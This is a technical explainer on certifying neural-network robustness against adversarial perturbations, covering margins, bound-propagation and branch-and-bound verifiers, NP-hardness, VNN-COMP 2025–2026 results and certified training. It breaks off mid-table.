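# Robustness certification for neural networks, and why uncertainty-based defences are hard to certify

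## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

Robustness certification is a branch of machine learning that seeks proofs about how a neural network behaves when its input changes a little. The network is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. The proof, called a certificate, usually shows that no change within a stated set can alter the network's prediction for a particular input. Researchers began to look for such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. The alterations can be too small to see or hear. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the discovery to two groups. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) by altering the input. Szegedy and co-workers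 independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name.

Most proposed defences against adversarial attacks came without proofs, and many of those failed against stronger or better-tuned attacks. Uncertainty-based defences compute a score for how unsure the model is and decline to answer when the score is too high, on the theory that a manipulated input will look unfamiliar and raise the score. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks all provide such scores. These defences usually lack a certificate, for reasons that differ by method. Explaining those reasons requires an exact statement of what a certificate guarantees.

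### The perturbation set and the margin

A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for every class k and predicts the class with the highest score. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. An attacker may replace x with x' = x + δ, where the change δ must stay within a budget ε. The perturbation set contains every input the attacker may choose, and is usually a ball of radius ε around x in some norm, which measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For an input with two numbers, the three balls are a square, a circle and a diamond. A common budget for images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale.

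The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

A positive margin means a correct prediction, so a certificate of correct classification at radius ε is a proof that m(x') > 0 for every x' in the perturbation set. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) expresses this as a minimisation problem, which is to find, for each rival class, the minimum over the ball of the correct score minus the rival score. If all these minima are positive, the network is robust at x. A certified radius is any radius for which such a proof exists.

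The statement covers the whole ball, so it does not matter how the attacker found x'. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, a 2017 paper that gave early guarantees of this type, points out that they hold for every method of generating adversarial examples, and for noise or sensor failure too, but only if the change stays inside the ball.

A stability certificate also does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, if a network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers can require both stability and correctness on a test set, where the correct labels are known, but in deployment the labels are unknown and a certificate can establish only stability.

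### The linear classifier, worked by hand

For one kind of model the minimum has a closed formula. A linear classifier computes each score as f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When the input moves by δ, the lead of class y over class k becomes

[f_y(x) − f_k(x)] + (w_y − w_k) · δ

Only the second term depends on the attacker. The most negative value it can reach is −ε‖w_y − w_k‖\*, where ‖·‖\* denotes the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector v is the largest value of |v · δ| over all δ of size at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The lead over class k survives as long as it exceeds ε times the dual norm, so the robust radius against that class is

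r_k = [f_y(x) − f_k(x)] / ‖w_y − w_k‖\*

and the radius of the prediction as a whole is the smallest r_k. The formula is exact: *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives, for the two-class case, the perturbation of precisely this size that reaches the decision boundary.

Take two classes, A and B, with weights w_A = (2, −1) and w_B = (−1, 3) and constants b_A = 1.5 and b_B = 0. At the input x = (2, 1) the scores are 4.5 for A and 1 for B. If A is correct, the margin is 3.5. This margin and the weight difference w_A − w_B = (3, −4) give the following radii.

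| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Exact radius | Nearest input where A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3.5 / 7 = 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3.5 / 5 = 0.7 | (1.58, 1.56) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3.5 / 4 = 0.875 | (2, 1.875) |

The same prediction has three different radii, so a radius without its norm means little.

We can add a third class C with weights (1.5, −0.5) and constant 0. Its score at x is 2.5, which makes it the runner-up and cuts the margin to 2. The weights of A and C differ by only (0.5, −0.5), so an ℓ∞ attacker needs a change of 2/1 = 2 to make their scores equal. Class B has the lowest score, but a change of only 0.5 brings it level with A. The calculation therefore has to compare A with each rival separately. A large margin doesn't guarantee a large radius, because the radius depends just as much on how quickly an attacker can reduce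 the margin.

That rate tends to grow with the number of inputs. Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, use the linear model to explain why adversarial examples exist. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and that norm is usually large in high dimension. With 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, the norm is 100, so changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 1.

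### Attacks and certificates approach the truth from opposite sides

Deep networks have no such formula. An evaluator can attack the network by searching the perturbation set for an x' that the network misclassifies. If the attack succeeds, the true radius cannot exceed the size of the change that worked. If it fails, the network may still be vulnerable. According to a tutorial page by the research group Locus Lab (2019), most attacks are heuristic and may miss the worst case in the region, so a weak attack with poor settings can make a useless defence look good.

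In the three-class example, the true ℓ2 radius of 0.7 lies between an attacker's overestimate and a certifier's underestimate. An attacker who changes only the first coordinate has to move it by 1.17 before B overtakes A, and would wrongly report that the prediction withstands any smaller change. A certifier might use only the classifier's Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Here L is about 3.83. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 · L times the size of the change, so dividing the margin of 2 by √2 · 3.83 certifies a radius of 0.37. This radius is correct but well below the true one, because the calculation combines the smallest lead (over C) with a worst-case rate that C's weights never produce.

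The same bracketing applies to a whole test set. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under all the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a certifier proves robust at the given radius. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack breaks 30 of those 90, and a certifier proves 45 robust. Empirical robust accuracy is then 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because the 15 images in the gap may be robust or may be broken by another attack. Better attacks and better proofs can only narrow the gap, by lowering empirical robust accuracy and raising certified accuracy respectively.

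A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker can break. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound. A certifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, so that a refusal to certify means an adversarial example exists. The Lipschitz calculation above is sound but incomplete, because it cannot prove robustness at ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, although the prediction is robust there. Most certifiers for large networks are also sound but incomplete, because exact verification of common networks is NP-complete and quickly becomes too slow as the networks grow.

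Kolter and Wong (2017) used a sound, incomplete certifier to detect adversarial examples by flagging every incoming input that it fails to certify at radius ε. This catches every adversarial example within the budget ε. If x' is an adversarial version of a correctly classified x, then x lies within ε of x' and has a different predicted label, so no sound certifier can certify x' at radius ε. The method may also flag harmless inputs, either because they lie near a decision boundary or because they are robust but the certifier cannot prove it.

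Some certifiers are deterministic, and their proofs have no exceptions. Others use random sampling, and they certify a non-robust input with probability at most α, which the user sets in advance, for instance at 0.1%. This probability is over the certifier's random samples, not over the points in the ball. A guarantee that 99.9% of the points in the ball are safe would be much weaker, because an attacker could search for the remaining 0.1%.

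### How ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks express uncertainty

All three uncertainty methods obtain several predictions for the same input, average them into one answer, and estimate the uncertainty from the full set of predictions.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks independently on the full training data, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order, and averaged their class probabilities. They recommended using five networks.

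Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's internal units at each step. MC dropout leaves it on after training. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the results.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The ideal prediction is an average over all possible weight settings, with each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. This average is an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a network of useful size. A common approximation is to fit a simpler distribution, draw a limited number of weight settings from it and average their predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes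 this approximation and several others.

Whether a model always gives the same output for the same input matters a great deal for certification. A trained deep ensemble does, because it is a fixed function. MC dropout and sampled Bayesian networks make new random draws for each prediction, so two runs on the same input can give different outputs.

Two formulas turn the collection of predictions into a score. Let p_c(x, w_m) be the probability that the m-th prediction, made with weights w_m, assigns to class c, and let p̄_c(x) be the average over all M predictions. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty:

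H(x) = − Σ_c p̄_c(x) log p̄_c(x)

Mutual information measures how far the individual predictions disagree. It is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI(x) = H(x) − (1/M) Σ_m H_m(x), where H_m(x) = − Σ_c p_c(x, w_m) log p_c(x, w_m)

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over two classes, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the predictive entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, which reflects the disagreement between the members. If both predict (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is again 1 bit but the mutual information is 0, which indicates an ambiguous input rather than disagreement. If both predict (0.9, 0.1), the predictive entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0, whether or not the first class is correct, because neither formula uses the correct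 label. An attacker who can steer the members to the same wrong answer therefore gets both an error and a low uncertainty score, which is the aim of attacks on uncertainty scores.

### What a defence that may abstain has to prove

To turn a score into a defence, the designer picks a threshold τ and has the system abstain, that is, refuse to give a prediction, whenever the uncertainty u(x) exceeds τ. This changes what a certificate has to establish. An altered input may now fool the classifier, provided that the system rejects it. The condition at a test input x with correct label y is:

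for every x' in the perturbation set, either the prediction at x' is y, or u(x') > τ

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also requires a robust detector to accept the unaltered x and classify it correctly. Otherwise, a system that rejects everything would count as robust.

To meet both requirements, a proof has to consider the classifier and the uncertainty score jointly. It cannot just show that the uncertainty exceeds τ across the entire ball, because x is in the ball and has to pass. If u is continuous and u(x) < τ, some region around x passes too, and the proof has to show that the predictions there are correct. Farther out, it may instead show that the uncertainty is high. It must rule out any x' in the ball at which the prediction is wrong and u(x') ≤ τ. Equivalently, the smallest uncertainty over all misclassified inputs in the ball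 has to exceed τ.

Tramèr proved that, if computing time is ignored, the option to abstain can at most double the radius at which robustness is achievable. Given a detector that meets both requirements at radius ε, he constructs an ordinary classifier, with no option to abstain, that is robust at radius ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the input and copies its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and copies that label instead. When the attacker has moved the original input x by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds lies within ε of x, so the detector's label for it must be correct. The search is far too slow for a deep network, so the construction does not provide a practical classifier.

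Some certified defences can abstain. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, trained networks with one or more extra output classes for "abstain" and certified that altered inputs land either in the correct class or in an abstain class. In their design, rejection is one more score to compare with the others. The prover must analyse a more complicated function when a defence rejects inputs because the entropy of an averaged prediction, or the disagreement among random draws, exceeds a threshold.

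### Pointwise and uniform bounds

A pointwise bound holds at one fixed input, while a uniform bound holds at all inputs in a set at once. A certificate needs a uniform bound. Without randomness the difference is easy to see, since m(x) = 3.5 at one input is a pointwise statement and m(x') > 0 throughout a ball is a uniform one. With randomness the difference is easy to miss, because it depends on whether "with high probability" comes before or after "for every input".

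- Pointwise: for every x' in the set, the bound holds at x' with probability at least 1 − α.
- Uniform: with probability at least 1 − α, the bound holds at every x' in the set.

Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, defines probabilistic certification in the second way, with "for all" inside the probability. An artificial example shows why this matters. Suppose a randomised procedure for estimating a network's uncertainty divides the perturbation set into 1,000 cells. Each run picks one cell uniformly at random and gives wrong estimates throughout that cell and correct ones elsewhere. For any input fixed before the run, the estimate is correct with probability 99.9%, which is a strong pointwise guarantee. But every run is wrong in some cell, so the probability that the procedure is correct on the whole set is zero. An attacker who can search the set after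 the random draw can find that cell.

Checking many points and adding up their failure probabilities does not give a guarantee for a whole ball. If each of N checks fails with probability at most α, the chance that any of them fails is at most Nα, so the method works for a short list of points. But a ball contains infinitely many points, and even a crude digital version contains far too many. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may only leave each number unchanged or move it one step up or down, there are already 3 to the power 3,072 possible perturbations, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

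The linear classifier's certificate used the scores at a single input, (2, 1), but it covers a whole ball because the weight difference limits how fast the lead can shrink as the input moves. For a deep network, the link between one input and the rest of the ball may be a Lipschitz constant, guaranteed ranges for the values inside the network, or a theorem about how the network votes under random noise. An uncertainty score needs such a link too. A hundred dropout passes at x estimate the average prediction and its spread at x, and a thousand passes estimate them more precisely. Neither gives any information about the spread at a nearby x' unless a separate argument connects the two inputs.

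## How are guaranteed bounds computed for a fixed network?

To certify a deterministic network, a verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. A positive bound certifies robustness, but a robust network can still get a negative bound, because the true minimum of the margin can be well above it. Verification methods differ in how close their bounds are to the true minimum and in how long they take to compute.

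Most methods for computing guaranteed bounds target networks with ReLUs. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a ReLU to each sum. These sums are called pre-activations. They are easy to analyse, as we saw with the linear classifier, so the difficulty comes from the kink in each ReLU at zero.

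A margin with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The two ReLUs always add up to |x|, because at least one of them is zero. The margin is therefore 1.5 − |x|. Its true minimum is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the prediction is robust.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on every value in the network, layer by layer. For an ℓ∞ ball, input i starts with the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

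In the example, both x and −x range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU ranges over [0, 1]. Subtracting the two highest values from 1.5 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, so the certificate fails. Both ranges are exact, but the verifier introduces an error when it combines them, because it treats the two ReLUs as independent when they depend on the same input. A margin of −0.5 would need both ReLUs to equal 1, which requires x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time.

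Bounding each score separately is imprecise in the same way for the three-class linear classifier of the previous section, even though it has no ReLU. Under an ℓ∞ change of size ε, the score of A can fall from 4.5 to 4.5 − 3ε, while the score of C can rise from 2.5 to 2.5 + 2ε. Separate bounds therefore certify a radius of only 0.4, although the true radius is 0.5 and C cannot match A's score until ε = 2. Subtracting the weights of C from those of A first, and then bounding the difference in scores, avoids this problem. Verifiers routinely do this at the last layer, but they cannot carry the subtraction back through a ReLU.

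In a deep network, the excess width of each range carries into the next layer and grows there, so interval bounds are usually far too loose for deep networks trained without certification in mind. Engineers use them mainly during training because they take little compute.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, so that every bound remains a function of the input. The verifier first needs a range [l, u] for each pre-activation z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u ≤ 0 it returns zero. Neither case needs an approximation. A ReLU is unstable if l < 0 < u, and then two bounds apply:

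ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Both ReLUs in the example have a minus sign, so replacing them with their upper lines gives a lower bound on the margin:

m(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (−x + 1)/2 = 0.5

The x terms cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. At x = 0, the middle of the interval, each line gives 0.5 although both ReLUs are zero. This error doesn't loosen the bound, because the minimum occurs at the two ends, where the lines are exact.

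CROWN, which Huan Zhang and co-workers published in 2018, applies this substitution to whole networks. It works back from the margin to the input, replacing each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a bound m(x) ≥ Λ · x + d, where Λ is a vector of weights and d is a constant. The smallest value of the right-hand side over a ball of radius ε around x₀ is Λ · x₀ + d − ε‖Λ‖\*, the same dual-norm formula as for the linear classifier. The verifier can compute the ranges [l, u] by running the same substitution on each hidden pre-activation as if it were the output, but this takes far more computation than interval arithmetic.

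The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely. A common rule sets it to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise, but a better choice can give a tighter bound. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1] equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower line αx gives (α − 0.5)x, whose minimum is −0.5 for both α = 0 and α = 1, but 0 for α = 0.5. The optimised version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' account of α,β-CROWN, which uses gradient ascent to improve the bounds on the hidden layers and the output together. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the certificate is still valid if the search stops early, though looser.

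Other verifiers, including CORA and PyRAT, track shared inputs with zonotopes, which store each value as a linear expression in shared variables plus a bounded error. In the example, a zonotope can represent ReLU(z) as z/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.5. When the verifier adds the expressions for the two ReLUs, x/2 and −x/2 cancel, so the sum is at most 1 and the lower bound is again 0.5.

### The limit of bounding one ReLU at a time

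Linear relaxation is exact in the example partly by luck. With two inputs, it can fail even with the best possible lines:

m(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for both inputs between −1 and 1

If both ReLUs are active, meaning that their pre-activations are positive, they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, their sum is also at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 0.5. Each pre-activation z ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 2)/2. The two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both ReLUs equal 1, but the lines allow each to be 1.5.

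Tighter ranges cannot help, since −2 and 2 are already exact. Nor can a different line, because no convex set smaller than the triangle formed by the upper line, zero and z itself contains the graph of a ReLU on that range. The verifier needs a constraint on both ReLUs together:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1

This inequality holds at the four corners of the square. Its left-hand side is convex and its right-hand side is linear, so it also holds on the rest of the square. It limits the sum to 2 and gives the exact bound of 0.5.

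In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues examined how much this limit matters in practice. They showed that many existing verifiers belong to one family, which relaxes each neuron separately, and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds this family allows. A large gap remained between these bounds and the results of attacks, for both normally and robustly trained networks, so better optimisation within the family could not close it.

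The barrier applies only to relaxations of single neurons. Singh and colleagues introduced constraints on small groups of ReLUs in the same year. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that can involve several neurons at once. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can also capture relations between neurons, but it takes much more computation.

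Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, measured this trade-off on a classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. At most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% in 156 minutes. When they ran a faster linear-programming verifier first and used the semidefinite one only on the inputs that the first failed to certify, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. In principle, the semidefinite verifier should have certified every input that the linear-programming one did, because its bounds are tighter, but its solver failed to converge on some inputs. Combining the two is safe because one valid proof is enough to certify an input. The robustness of the other 12% that could be robust is unknown, because they were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

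### Branch and bound

A verifier can also shrink the region until simple bounds are good enough. Branch and bound repeats three steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current region. If it is positive, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for an adversarial example. If the search finds one, the network is not robust and the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and go back to step 1 for each part.

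In the one-input example, splitting at x = 0 produces the regions [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−1, 0]. Even plain intervals now give 0.5, because on each half one ReLU has the range [0, 1] and the other is fixed at zero, which rules out the impossible combination in which both equal 1.

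Halving the input range works well when there are few inputs, but for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, halving each range once would produce 2^3,072 boxes. Verifiers of image classifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU instead, with z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other, so that the ReLU is linear in each branch.

The two-input example needs two such splits. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, its ReLU is zero, the upper line limits the other ReLU to 2, and the bound is 0.5. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, linear relaxation still gives only −0.5, so the verifier splits this region on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The bound is then 0.5 in both parts. Together, the three regions complete the proof, which the best single-neuron relaxation could not do on the whole square.

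The verifier must also use the constraint that defines each branch, and β-CROWN, the other half of the tool's name, does so without a separate optimisation program. In a branch with z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the function being bounded, for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the function within the branch, so a lower bound on the new function is also a lower bound on the old one there. For example, the function z on [−1, 1] has a minimum of −1 over the full range but 0 on the branch z ≥ 0. With β = 1, the verifier bounds z − z = 0 and obtains the correct minimum of 0 for the branch, although it still minimises over the full range. As with α, any permitted β is sound, and gradient ascent finds a good one. The calculation uses the same operations as running a network, so a graphics processor can handle many branches in parallel.

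Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete because once every unstable ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is linear on the remaining region, and for an ℓ∞ ball a linear program finds the exact minimum. But the number of regions can reach 2^k for k unstable ReLUs, which is about 10^15 when k is 50. Good bounds reduce this number by letting the verifier finish a region long before it has fixed every sign.

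### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with output a, the encoding adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. In the one-input example, setting both δ variables to 1 forces x = 0, where the margin is 1.5. In the other settings, the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 1, so the solver finds the true minimum of 0.5.

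The upper line also follows from this encoding if δ may be a fraction. For l = −1 and u = 1, the last two constraints are a ≤ δ and a ≤ z + 1 − δ. Adding them gives 2a ≤ z + 1, so a is at most (z + 1)/2, which is the upper line. Dropping the whole-number requirement on δ therefore gives the linear relaxation, and a mixed-integer solver restores the requirement by branching on δ. Narrow ranges [l, u] make the relaxed problem tighter, so α,β-CROWN combines this encoding with ranges from α-CROWN, though only for smaller networks.

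A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for an x in the ball with m(x) ≤ 0, treating each ReLU as a logical choice between "z ≥ 0 and a = z" and "z ≤ 0 and a = 0". Any solution is an input that ties or changes the prediction, and if no combination of choices has a solution, the prediction is certified. In the one-input example, the case with ReLU(x) active and ReLU(−x) inactive requires 1.5 − x ≤ 0, so x must be at least 1.5, which is outside the permitted range. The other cases have no solution in that range either.

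When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, a modern solver derives a rule that excludes the same conflict elsewhere in the search, so it doesn't have to list every case. The verifier NeuralSAT applies this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, to neural networks.

### What NP-completeness implies

All these complete methods can take exponential time, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the input and output. Searching for an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball is a problem of this form. Checking a proposed input is quick, but an algorithm that always decided the question quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt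 that one exists.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause. The proof represents true as 1 and false as 0, so the unit ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 if the values break this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. A second expression, ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), rules out values between 0 and 1 because it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The network sums each type of term separately, and some input makes both sums zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

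The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so some networks can still be easy to verify, and a fast, incomplete method can still prove many inputs robust. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, with 300 hidden units and five inputs each. Verification then took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Four tools also solved all 100 of the competition's problems on networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

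Hard cases occur in practice, even for networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness problems from six such image classifiers. It left 5% of the problems unsettled overall, and 14% for the worst network.

### What current verifiers can prove

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each instance combines a network, a property and a time limit. The property is often robustness around one input, but it can also be a safety rule for a controller or an error limit for a power-grid model. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing for an undecided instance, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more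 than 93.75% of the time. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

The regular track of 2026 had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished without a recorded error.

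α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much of this takes more than basic methods. It ran an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branching, and solved 46%. It proved none of the CIFAR-100 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching somewhat, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify.

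*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95.4%. On the same 16 benchmarks in 2026, it solved 96.5%. Its overall share was lower in 2026 because that year's track added eight benchmarks, on which it solved 82.7% of the instances.

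| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
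| TinyImageNet (images, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (large image classifier) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Small differences between the years mean little, because the instances were not identical. For example, the SafeNLP set had 647 counterexamples in 2025 and 662 in 2026. The improvement on CIFAR-100, however, is large enough to suggest real progress.

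The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and have two or three layers. They are harder because the attacker may change every pixel by 1/255, and because a transformer contains more complicated operations than ReLUs. The organisers' networks are also far smaller than modern language models. The percentages don't estimate how many ordinary inputs a verifier could certify, since benchmark proposers often remove the easy cases, and sometimes the ones that a standard attack breaks.

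The organisers' totals for wrong answers do not measure how often a tool declared a vulnerable network safe, because they include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, after none in 2025. It occurred on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, the verifier nnenum had 58 and a tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

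They can also miss false proofs. For most instances nobody knows the right answer, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to ACT's claims, but this was unlikely anyway because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a strong attack could break. Scores on each benchmark are scaled to the best tool's result, so ACT's unconfirmed result accounted for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost overall.

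A similar claim proved wrong the year before. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and came first on that benchmark, but α,β-CROWN submitted counterexamples for 29 of the same 200. At least 19 instances therefore had both a reported proof and a counterexample. When the organisers rescored the results with a small allowance for rounding errors, they marked 19 of NNV's answers wrong, and its score on the benchmark dropped to zero. On larger networks NNV can use a method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

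Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof usually comes without a comparable check, so users have to trust the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to submit their proofs as well.

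## Can networks be trained or built so that they are easier to certify?

How much a verifier can prove depends on the network as well as on the verifier. Adversarial training, the standard defence without guarantees, alters inputs at every training step to fool the network, then trains the network on them. The resulting networks withstand attacks fairly well, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, it classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under a strong suite of attacks, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within a time limit of 1,000 seconds. They then trained a network of the same architecture to be easier to certify.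 Its accuracy under attack was a little lower, at 68.4%, but the verifier certified 65.1% of the images.

### Training on the worst-case margin

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so a larger margin gives a smaller loss. Certified training replaces m with a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. With more classes, it uses a lower bound m_k on the margin over each incorrect class k, and the loss becomes log(1 + Σ_k e^(−m_k)).

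The one-input example from the previous section, m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), gives three different losses at x = 0 with ε = 1.

| Type of training | Margin in the loss | Loss |
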